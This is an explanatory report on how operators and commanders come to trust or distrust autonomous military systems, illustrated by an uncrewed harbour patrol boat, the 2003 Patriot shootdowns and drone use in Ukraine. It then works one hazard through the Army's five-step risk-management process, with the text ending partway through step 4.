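# Trust in complex autonomous systems and how operational risk management builds it

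## What trust, autonomy and operational risk management mean

Engineers, psychologists and safety officers all study trust in autonomous systems, which are machines that choose their own actions towards a goal, within set limits, without continuous human control. Armed forces need someone to decide whether to send such a machine out and someone to sit at the console while it is out. They usually make the first decision through operational risk management, a routine of identifying hazards, adding controls and having one named person accept or refuse the remaining risk.

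Suppose a commander must decide whether to send an uncrewed patrol boat through a harbour at dusk, while ferries and fishing boats with people aboard are moving there. The boat steers itself, and as long as the radio link holds, an operator on shore can watch its sensor picture and stop it. Keeping the boat at the pier is also risky, because either a crewed boat goes instead and its sailors face any danger on the patrol, or nobody watches the harbour.

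Singapore's defence ministry reports in *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* (MINDEF, 2025) that the navy's 17-metre uncrewed boats began patrols in January 2025 in a strait that more than 1,000 vessels use every day. Beforehand, engineers ran the collision-avoidance software through 12 million km of simulated traffic without a collision. The boats also logged over 1,000 hours of autonomous running at sea, and no human had to intervene. This is a good record, but more than 99 per cent of the distance was simulated, since 1,000 hours at 25 knots covers only about 46,000 km.

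A US Navy test off California went worse. One autonomous boat stalled, and a second hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. A person with direct knowledge blamed a mixture of software failures and human error. Neither case is enough for a commander to decide whether to trust a different boat in a different harbour. More commanders will soon face that decision. Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026) includes a Navy official's forecast that the service will go from around four medium uncrewed vessels in April 2026 to more than 30 by 2030, alongside thousands of smaller craft.

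### Automation, autonomy and AI

People often use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but automation is the broader term. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, such as an autopilot that holds a heading. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses "autonomy" to mean delegating a task to a machine that can then work without external control. For example, an autonomous patrol boat receives a destination and picks its own way around a ferry.

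The same guidebook defines artificial intelligence (AI), a means to autonomy, as the ability of machines to do what normally takes human intelligence. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system picks up its behaviour from data instead of from explicit programming. An autonomous system need not use machine learning. Singapore's boats avoid collisions by following rules that engineers wrote to match the international regulations for ships at sea. In the guidebook's example, a self-driving army truck might use a learned model to interpret camera images, hand-written rules to plan the route, and other software to turn their output into braking and steering. It is therefore more useful for a commander to ask which decisions depend on a learned component than whether the system uses AI.

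Definitions of autonomy vary between countries. Britain's Ministry of Defence has used a stricter one, under which an autonomous system understands high-level intent, perceives its surroundings and chooses among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Krause (2021) reviews that definition in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* and argues that autonomy is a matter of degree, depending on the command relationship between people and machine, which decisions people hand over, and how mature the machine is.

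### Who approves what

Military writers describe a person's role in an autonomous system as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in to stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without oversight during the action, though people have set its task and limits beforehand.

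In the harbour, a boat thirty seconds from a ferry would not have time to wait for permission to turn, so requiring approval for each action would not work. Supervision with a veto is more realistic, but it works only if the operator notices the danger in time and the radio link holds. A commander who authorises a supervised passage therefore also authorises the boat to continue unsupervised for as long as the link is down. For this reason, the Department of Defense wants testers to examine how systems switch between levels of human involvement, and to include cases where the expected human intervention never comes.

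The level of autonomy can also differ between functions of one machine. On the Singapore navy's unmanned boats, an operator on shore sets the mission and plots the course, and the boat then navigates itself. A team leader beside the operator controls the weapons remotely (Tham, 2025, *Navy's unmanned vessels patrolling S'pore waters*).

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review such a system before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover software that only steers a boat, but the department recommends the directive's principles for all autonomous systems.

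These terms are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new version of the directive. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine in which humans would move from initiating actions to monitoring actions that AI initiates. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present.

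### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter because, if the harbour were empty and the boat cost nothing, the commander could send it without trusting it.

Reliance is what a person does, such as letting the boat continue, following its advice or taking over the helm. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the boat's steering but have no time to engage it, or distrust it but leave it running because two other boats need attention. Takeover counts therefore reflect workload and self-confidence as well as trust.

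Razin and Alexander (2024) define trust differently in *Developing AI Trust*, which cites a count of more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. In their definition, a person who trusts something gives it power over certain goals, believing that they could not have accomplished those goals better alone. This captures the comparison the commander is making between this boat and a crewed one. But it also makes handing over power part of trust itself, which makes it harder than under Lee and See's definition to ask whether a person's attitude and behaviour agree.

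Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things. The people working with it must also dependably use it correctly. Many discussions miss this last requirement. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are bad at that, so the car is not trustworthy, however well its software drives the rest of the time.

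On this account, trustworthiness depends partly on how a machine and its crew fit together, but it is separate from anyone's opinion of the machine. It also depends on the setting. The patrol boat may deserve trust at noon in open water but not at dusk among ferries. This is why engineers write down an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and enemy action in which they intend a system to work.

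Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is in the current conditions. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capability warrants, and undertrust is less. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. An operator who is equally confident in the boat in flat calm and in heavy rain has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right functions at the right times. For example, an operator might rightly trust the boat to hold its course but doubt its ability to detect a small wooden dinghy.

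Poor specificity can be deadly. In the 2003 Iraq war the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but had been trained to trust the system. They list confidence from earlier successes as one of many contributing causes. Success against missiles was poor evidence about how the system would classify friendly aircraft.

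Calibrating trust is therefore a different goal from increasing it. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, while testers should try to assess trust and trustworthiness accurately.

### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for what people do with automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off, as when the Singapore operator plots a course and lets the boat follow it. Misuse is relying on automation too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which reduced the benefits the mills could have gained.

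Parasuraman and Riley's fourth category is abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who still work with it. If the navy bought the patrol boat to save crew and then gave one operator six boats to watch, some of the fault for a later collision would lie with whoever set up the job, even if it looked like misuse by the operator. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse.

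### Why complexity strains trust

Trust matters most when nobody can fully understand the machine. Lee and See describe trust as a replacement for supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. But the machine's complexity also removes the usual reasons for trusting it.

Learned behaviour is one reason complex autonomous systems are hard to check. An engineer can read a written rule, such as "give way to a vessel crossing from starboard", and check that the software contains it. A trained model is a large collection of numbers, and reading them does not tell the engineer how the model will respond to a ferry against a low sun. Krause notes that even a model's designers may be unable to explain why it reached a particular decision. Singapore's written collision rules avoid part of this problem, though they still depend on the sensor data.

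Light, rain, sea state, traffic, radio interference and the behaviour of other skippers can also combine in more ways than anyone can test. Ten such factors with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations, even without considering the order in which things happen. An enemy will also look for the combination that the testers missed. For software whose inner workings engineers cannot inspect, the Department of Defense lists the consequence as unknown performance in untested scenarios.

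Defence software teams increasingly release small updates in quick succession, and commanders want them to because enemy tactics also change. But an operator who learned to trust the boat in March may be supervising different software in May, and some of what the operator learned no longer applies. Directive 3000.09 requires fresh tests after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded, but no similar procedure corrects what the operator learned from the earlier version.

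Tate compares the situation to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

### Operational risk management

Operational risk management is a five-step cycle in which a unit identifies hazards, assesses them, decides on controls, applies the controls and supervises the result. A hazard is a condition that could cause injury, loss of equipment or mission failure, such as a ferry crossing the patrol route in poor light. A control is any measure that makes the hazard less likely or less harmful, such as a speed limit or an escort boat. A named authority must accept or refuse the risk that remains, called residual risk. The cycle grew out of accident prevention. The US Army adopted it in the early 1990s to reduce losses in training and combat, and the other services followed later in the decade. In banking, the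 term instead means managing losses from failed internal processes, staff errors, computer faults and outside events such as fraud.

Operational risk management assumes that the person who accepts a risk has some basis for judging its size. On a crewed boat, much of that basis is the commander's knowledge of the crew. Autonomy shifts safety responsibility from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester, so the commander must depend on evidence from strangers.

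Each person needs something different from that evidence. In Tate's terms, the commander needs assurance, or enough justified confidence to authorise the boat for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator needs to rely on the boat appropriately from minute to minute, which also takes training, familiarity and a usable display. Tate rejects the common idea that developers can "build in" trust through design and testing. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that US defence research nonetheless leaned towards that idea, with much work on features such as transparency and reliability but few programmes that directly studied trust between people and machines.

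A long test report may justify more confidence in the patrol boat, but the operator may never see it. One near miss on the screen may badly shake the operator's confidence even if it proves very little about the boat. The commander's decision therefore raises the questions of which evidence should change people's trust in an autonomous system and whether that evidence does change it.

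## Why operators trust too much or too little

An operator on shore who never sees the patrol boat's test report has to base trust on other information. Lee and See sort that information into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done before, including every ferry the patrol boat has steered around while this operator was watching. Process is how the machine works. An operator who knows that the boat gives way to vessels on its starboard side, and thinks the rule sensible, can anticipate its turns. Purpose is what the designers built the machine for, and whether people now use it for that. A boat designed for surveys in open water might run well in a harbour for weeks and still be unsuited to working there.

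People also use what they know about one basis of trust to guess at the others. An operator who has seen the boat turn early for a dozen ferries may infer that it follows a cautious rule, and then expect it to turn early for a swimmer. The operator is then trusting a function that perhaps nobody has tested. Lee and See add that trust with only one basis tends to be volatile, and that trust based only on a record of reliability breaks more easily than trust based on understanding an agent's motives.

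Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of a large autonomous underwater vehicle still in development. Their answers cover all three bases of trust. One said that a mistake once a week would destroy trust. Others wanted to follow how the vehicle reaches a decision, or asked about the manufacturer's reputation and whether they could reach the design team after delivery. The sample was small and the interviewees were imagining the job, so this is evidence of what people say they would want. Participants were more willing to hand over control if they kept a sense of personal agency, even when they could not actually intervene. This should worry a safety officer, because a stop button that does nothing could raise trust in the vehicle without making it any safer.

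Explanations have a similar problem. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. But this doesn't show that the trust is well placed, because a fluent explanation of a bad decision may also persuade people.

Two operators with the same information can still trust a system to different degrees. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and traced the differences to disposition, situation and learning. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from the system's reputation and from using it. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults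 in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States. A similar gap between allies could make joint operations harder. But such national figures are not very reliable, since an older study of attitudes to robots found Americans the most positive.

Keeping trusting people away from the console may be a mistake. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. This may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily when a machine's capability changes.

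### Which factors matter most

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) estimates the strength of these influences by pooling the results of earlier studies. It collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experiments. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. For the experiments, the paper uses Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

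The robot's own performance, such as its reliability and false-alarm rate, mattered most. It correlated with trust at 0.34, and in experiments its effect on trust was 0.71 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the better robot reported more trust than about three quarters of the people with the worse one.

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock and colleagues, kept the grouping into human, robot and context factors and identified more factors that significantly influence trust. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), robot factors still had the strongest influence in the update, but a user's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots now mattered too. Kalluri (2026) quotes effect sizes from the update in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*.

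| Factor | 2011 correlation | 2011 experiments (d) | 2021 correlation, as Kalluri quotes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot attributes, such as appearance | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Environment (team and task) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Some of these numbers are weak. The 0.71 and the figure for human factors each come from only two experiments, and the two on human factors disagreed sharply. Hancock and colleagues warned in 2011 that the missing human effect might only reflect a lack of research, and the update supports this. Kalluri's figures are second-hand, and he gives two study counts for the same review, 142 and 69. The larger is the sum of the counts for six sub-categories, so it may count some studies more than once.

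The ranking is probably more reliable than the sizes of the correlations. Even so, squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, which is about 12 per cent for 0.34 and 36 per cent for 0.60. Most of the variation in trust between people is therefore associated with something other than the robot's performance, so a commander cannot assume that operators will trust a boat in proportion to its reliability. The 2011 review also relied almost entirely on studies that asked people about their trust once, after a session, so it misses how trust changed during the session.

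### How trust changes with experience

Trust starts to form before the first session, through reputation and gossip. A person's general tendency to trust has the most influence at that stage, and experience then displaces it. *More Than a Feeling* reports an experiment in which this tendency correlated at 0.42 with people's initial trust in a robot and at 0.40 with their trust in the first trial. By the second trial the correlation was 0.20 and no longer statistically significant. The sample was so small that a correlation had to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so the drop is suggestive at best.

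Failures early in that process can reduce trust in ways that later measurements miss. Desai and colleagues (2013) tracked people's trust while they worked with a robot whose reliability dropped at different points. Trust fell after early drops, but the usual end-of-run questionnaire did not detect the loss. They also found that trust had inertia, meaning it lagged behind the robot's performance. An operator whose first evening with the patrol boat includes a near miss may supervise it differently for some time, even if a survey a month later looks normal.

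Researchers often describe trust as quick to lose and slow to gain. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a mathematical model that allows for this. In its simplest form, trust after the next update is

T(next) = A × T(now) + B × P + G × w

where P is the machine's latest performance, w stands for fixed conditions in the environment, and A, B and G are numbers that the researchers estimate from data. The model switches to a different set of numbers when performance falls below a threshold, so a bad result can move trust further than a good one. To estimate them, 51 volunteers supervised a simulated team of robots searching a square 50 km on each side for 30 survivors. Each volunteer had a one-minute practice and two full sessions, and could set the radius of the robots' formation anywhere from 1 to 10 km. A wide formation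 moved faster and a narrow one detected survivors better. The team then fitted models to each volunteer, to clusters of similar volunteers and to the whole group, and suggested the cluster version for displays that estimate an operator's trust without constant questions.

People can still come to trust a machine even though they lose trust faster than they gain it. Kalluri puts the ratio from the 2021 meta-analysis at about 1.5, so one failure lowers trust about as much as one and a half successes raise it. If nothing else affected trust, ten trips with nine successes would add 9 points and subtract 1.5, and trust would keep rising for any machine that succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. An operator's trust could therefore drift upwards for a boat that failed on one trip in three, which would be unacceptable in a harbour.

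In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, 73.2 on the model's scale, and the lowest rate of task success, 33.4 per cent. Productivity was highest in the scenario with the lowest trust. The programmer chose the rules by which trust changes, including rules that let it recover, so the result shows that trust can fail to match performance under plausible rules, but not how often this happens in real crews.

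Trust usually recovers only partly after a failure. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that failed three times and then apologised, denied the fault, explained it or promised to do better. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial worked worst. Partial recovery is not necessarily bad for a patrol boat. If the boat still has the fault after the third failure, an apology that restored the operator's trust would leave that trust worse calibrated. An explanation is useful when it helps the operator predict the next failure, for example by showing that the boat loses track of small craft in heavy rain.

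### Too much trust

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the main military case of overtrust. On 23 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft was descending towards the battery, and the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The crew could not see the aircraft. They had a radar track labelled as a threat, and they received no friendly reply when the battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment.

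The Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their picture of the airspace with other units'. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

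Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the software mistook it for a ballistic missile. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon on both losses concluded that the system's operating rules were largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack. The war instead involved nine engagements with ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once. The task force also faulted combat identification and the links between batteries, and called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training to make that possible.

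The crews trusted the machine too much because the army had taught them to and the equipment gave them little basis for questioning it. Telling crews to be more sceptical would not have changed the training or the equipment.

Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on automated systems automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and a Volvo experiment in which people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. In that experiment, published by Victor and colleagues in 2018, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable car on a test track until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Although reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the instructions covered the car's limits, 21 of them crashed. They could see the obstacle but expected the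 car to deal with it. Requiring an operator to watch a screen may fail in the same way.

In *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, Thorne describes a more recent case, which CNN investigated. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Drawing on open and classified material, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. Aircraft had taken off and a boarding party was getting ready when an official looked more closely and found the mistake.

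Several people handled that claim before anyone checked it. Once it looked like an ordinary report, readers had reason to trust it as they would an analyst's work, because the format is normally a sign of how a report was produced. Thorne recommends testing AI output against independent sources and labelling it so that everyone who relies on it can see where it came from. The label would help only if readers had time to act on it, and CNN's sources described growing pressure to produce intelligence faster.

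### Too little trust

In 2007 the US Army sent SWORDS, a remotely controlled ground robot with a gun, to Iraq. It was fully operational, but according to Hancock and colleagues, soldiers never used it in the field because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to work safely in danger. SWORDS was an armed version of the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot. One bomb-disposal unit was so fond of its Talon that it named it Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the US medal for troops wounded in action. Soldiers reasonably set a higher standard for trusting the armed robot, since an unexpected movement could kill the soldier beside it, while the same fault in a bomb-disposal robot might break the robot's arm.

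It is therefore hard to say whether the soldiers undertrusted SWORDS, because nobody knows how often it would have malfunctioned in combat, where it was never used. Hancock and colleagues mention other military robots that never came "out of the box", often because they had a bad reputation or looked hard to operate. Such disuse can perpetuate itself. An operator who relies too much on a machine will eventually see it fail, perhaps with terrible consequences, but a unit that never uses its robot doesn't get the experience that could change its mind. Nobody investigates whether an unused robot might have prevented a casualty, either.

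Crews and managers have also silenced warning systems that worked. In 1987, Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of a passenger train, and 16 people died. US accident investigators mainly blamed the driver, who was impaired by marijuana, but they also found that someone had taped over the warning whistle in the cab. In 1997, a Korean Air jumbo jet hit a hill on approach to Guam, killing 228 people. The aviation authority had a ground system there that warned controllers of aircraft flying too low, but had restricted it because of nuisance alarms. Investigators found that the system would have given about a minute's warning without the restriction.

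Ignoring alarms can be rational for operators. Suppose a detector on a patrol boat catches 99 per cent of small craft on a collision course and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of harmless cases. If one contact in a thousand is really on a collision course, then 100,000 contacts will produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of alarms are real, so an operator who silences one will usually be right, but a real one may mean a collision with a family in a dinghy. This is one reason the designers of Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls a fighter out of an imminent crash, tried hard to keep it from intervening when the pilot did not need it.

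The same arithmetic applied to the Patriots. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a "missile" label deserves much less trust than the software's accuracy in tests suggests. The crews needed to know how rare real missiles were that day, as well as how accurate the software was.

### When people rely on machines they may not trust

In the war in Ukraine, people rely on autonomy under pressures that have little to do with their opinion of it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, lists these pressures. Since 2024 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has hunted Ukrainian drone crews behind the front, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the troops they should have. A drone that needs less guidance needs fewer people near the front, so commanders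 have reason to use it even if a skilled pilot would fly it better.

Jamming can also give operators reason to use software they distrust. According to Thorne, Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets. Some lock onto a target so that the drone can finish its attack after jamming cuts the link. An operator might expect the software to hit four times in ten and a manual attack through heavy jamming to succeed once in ten. That operator should choose the software despite distrusting it. The calculation changes if the other six attempts might hit civilians, and an observer could not tell from the number of launches whether the operator had considered that risk.

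A heavy workload can lead the people who approve targets to rely too much on a system. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and humans still validate the targets. At that rate, ten analysts working forty hours each would have two minutes per target if they did nothing else. The Cipher Brief article warns that exhausted staff may end up rubber-stamping targets they cannot re-evaluate. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, by contrast, can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than supervised autonomy would. With Octopus, people decide in advance how much to rely on the drone, when they write the rules of engagement.

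Pressure can move trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) cites research suggesting that people may trust robots less in complex, mentally demanding settings, because they struggle to follow what the robots are doing, and that people short of time may over-rely on robots without assessing them.

### Can soldiers trust a weapon as they trust each other?

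Konaev and colleagues write that the US military wants intelligent machines to become trusted partners to their operators, though they judge that today's systems are still largely tools. Heather Roff and David Danks argued in *Trust but Verify*, a 2018 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, that autonomous weapons cannot gain that kind of trust under current practice.

Roff and Danks start from the trust people place in ordinary equipment, which requires only reliability. A soldier trusts a rifle because it does the same thing every time. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to its surroundings, so in the changing conditions of war it will not be predictable enough for this kind of trust. Soldiers cannot fully predict each other either, but they have a deeper trust that comes from knowing each other's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks conclude that a warfighter needs something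 like this deeper trust in an autonomous weapon. They argue that current ways of buying weapons, training with them and deploying them leave no room to develop it, and they discuss changes that might make room for it.

The usual reply is that soldiers do not need a weapon to share their values if it behaves predictably within stated limits. Tate's definition of trustworthiness likewise requires dependable behaviour but not shared values. Much trust between people is also less intimate than the comradeship Roff and Danks have in mind. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. The interviewees in *Trust your MUM* similarly asked about the manufacturer and its support team. On this view, the soldier trusts the people who built, tested and approved the weapon, who have values and can answer for them.

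The reply is strongest where the limits are narrow and hold up under attack. An interceptor that protects a fixed site from incoming drones, in airspace closed to other aircraft, may need nothing more. The reply is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians, because the enemy can push the weapon outside the conditions its designers planned for. The Tornado case adds another difficulty. The Patriot's software applied its criteria as written, and an engineer with the code and the flight path could have predicted the result, but the crew at the console could not. For the reply to work, the person relying on the weapon must be able to predict what it will do and tell when it has left its limits.

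## How the five steps of risk management work on an autonomous system

An operator who cannot inspect the patrol boat's software needs to know at least its limits. A military unit uses operational risk management to work out those limits and write them down before the boat sails. The US armed services, which now mostly call the process "risk management", share five steps that the U.S. Army manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) describes in detail. The manual's sample hazards include loose cargo, unsecured hatches and drivers who overtake in the wrong place, so applying the steps to a machine that makes its own decisions takes some interpretation.

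### How much time a unit has

A unit with more time can go through the steps more thoroughly. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* describes three levels. In-depth risk management is for work without a pressing deadline, such as designing new equipment. It can include simulation, prototype tests, long-term monitoring and fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Deliberate risk management is the planning that experienced people do together before a mission. Time-critical risk management happens just before or during the task, when there is only time for a quick mental or spoken assessment. The Army has only two levels, deliberate and real-time.

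The Navy found the five steps impractical under time pressure, so it teaches sailors a shorter routine called ABCD: assess the situation, balance resources, communicate, then do and debrief. The routine takes time and relies on the sailor's earlier experience, which an operator new to the patrol boat lacks. When the boat is thirty seconds from a ferry, its software makes most of the time-critical decisions, and the engineers shaped those decisions months earlier without seeing this harbour.

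The Navy has also replaced its instruction on operational risk management, OPNAVINST 3500.39, which it had earlier planned only to revise. The new instruction, OPNAVINST 3058.1, covers what the Navy calls the Navy Risk Control System. Commands no longer have to appoint an operational risk manager or meet annual training requirements, because the Navy sees managing risk as an everyday job that people learn through practice and mentoring. Each command has an Accountable Person, who owns its risks and cannot delegate that responsibility. This makes it clearer who answers for a bad decision, but a command without a risk manager may have nobody whose job is to notice that its risk assessments are out of date.

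### One hazard through the five steps

In this example, the danger is that the patrol boat hits a vessel with people aboard while crossing the harbour at dusk. The judgements are invented, but the risk levels come from the Army's matrix.

Step 1 is to identify the hazards. Planners list them using what they know about the mission, the enemy, the terrain and weather, their own troops and equipment, the time available and the civilians nearby, along with accident data and reports from earlier missions. The Army wants them to describe each hazard as a condition rather than as the accident it leads to, such as tripping or a collision. Planners therefore split the danger into a source, a mechanism and an outcome. On the patrol boat, the source might be small wooden craft crossing the route against a low sun. The mechanism is that the boat's sensors detect them too late for it to turn, and the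 outcome is a collision.

Planners look for the source by asking why until they have no further answer. The boat might detect a dinghy late because wood reflects radar poorly and the sun blinds the camera. If the detector is a trained model, perhaps nobody knows why the software doesn't compensate. When a lorry skids, the questions end at a root cause such as a wet road, but with a learned component they may end because the engineers can't explain any further, and a worksheet may not show the difference.

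In step 2, planners estimate how severe the harm would be and how probable it is, then look up the risk level in a matrix.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

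Any accident that could kill someone is catastrophic, so the collision belongs in the top row. Probability is harder to judge, and the U.S. Army puts rough numbers on only two of the five categories. A frequent event will happen within about 500 exposures to the hazard, and a likely one within about 1,000. An occasional event happens sporadically and may or may not occur during a deployment. A seldom event usually needs several things to go wrong at once, and planners assume that an unlikely one will not happen.

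Suppose the boat passes close enough to 20 vessels a night to risk hitting them. If one pass in 1,000 ended in a collision, the unit would expect a collision about every seven weeks. The boat has a good record from its sea trials, but it has never worked in this harbour at dusk, so the staff rate the likelihood "occasional", which makes the risk High. A rating of "seldom" would also have made it High.

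Step 3 is to develop controls and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The Army prefers to deal with a hazard at its source through engineering. If that isn't enough, units add administrative measures and then protective equipment. For the boat, engineers could cap its speed at 8 knots, program a keep-out zone around the ferry lane and make the boat stop if it loses its radio link. At 8 knots, the boat would take about 49 seconds to reach a drifting dinghy detected 200 metres ahead, compared with about 16 seconds at 25 knots. The unit could also sail only when visibility exceeds two nautical miles, ask the harbour authority to warn local skippers, and give each operator just one boat to watch.

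Each control should specify who does what, where, when and how, so that a supervisor can check it. For example, "The duty operator recalls the boat when the harbour visibility gauge reads less than two nautical miles" is specific enough to check, while "The operator will monitor traffic" is too vague.

The staff then return to the matrix with the controls in mind. If they now judge a collision "unlikely", the residual risk is Medium. That is the lowest level in the top row, so reducing the probability alone can't bring the risk down to Low. For that, the staff would have to show that a collision couldn't kill anyone. At 8 knots the boat hits with only about a tenth of the energy it would have at 25 knots, but a collision could still drown someone in a dinghy.

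Lowering the likelihood from "occasional" to "unlikely" is a large step, and the staff cannot tell from the matrix whether their controls justify it. The Navy's guide includes useful questions for this decision, such as how reliable each control is, whether it depends on other processes and whether it has a back-up. In the harbour, the operator sees the traffic and sends the stop command over the same radio link. Jamming would disable both functions, so the staff should not count them as independent controls.

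A commander then accepts or refuses the residual risk. The Army wants the responsible commander to set a risk tolerance, the highest risk that subordinates may accept. If the tolerance is Medium, the harbour commander can approve the patrol. If the residual risk had stayed High, the commander would have to refer the decision to the next level up. The expected benefit must also outweigh the potential loss, so the commander again compares the patrol with one by a crewed boat. The mission's overall risk is at least as high as that of its worst hazard, and several smaller hazards together can push it higher.

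Other people may have accepted some of the boat's risks before the commander saw it. The Department of the Navy requires anyone who accepts a risk while buying equipment to formally communicate that risk to the people who will use the equipment.

In step 4, the unit puts the controls in place. Someone loads the keep-out zone and checks its position, the operators rehearse losing the link, and the harbour authority issues its warning. The residual risk rating is valid only once people have done these things. If the boat sails without the keep-out zone, the staff have no basis for the Medium rating on the worksheet.

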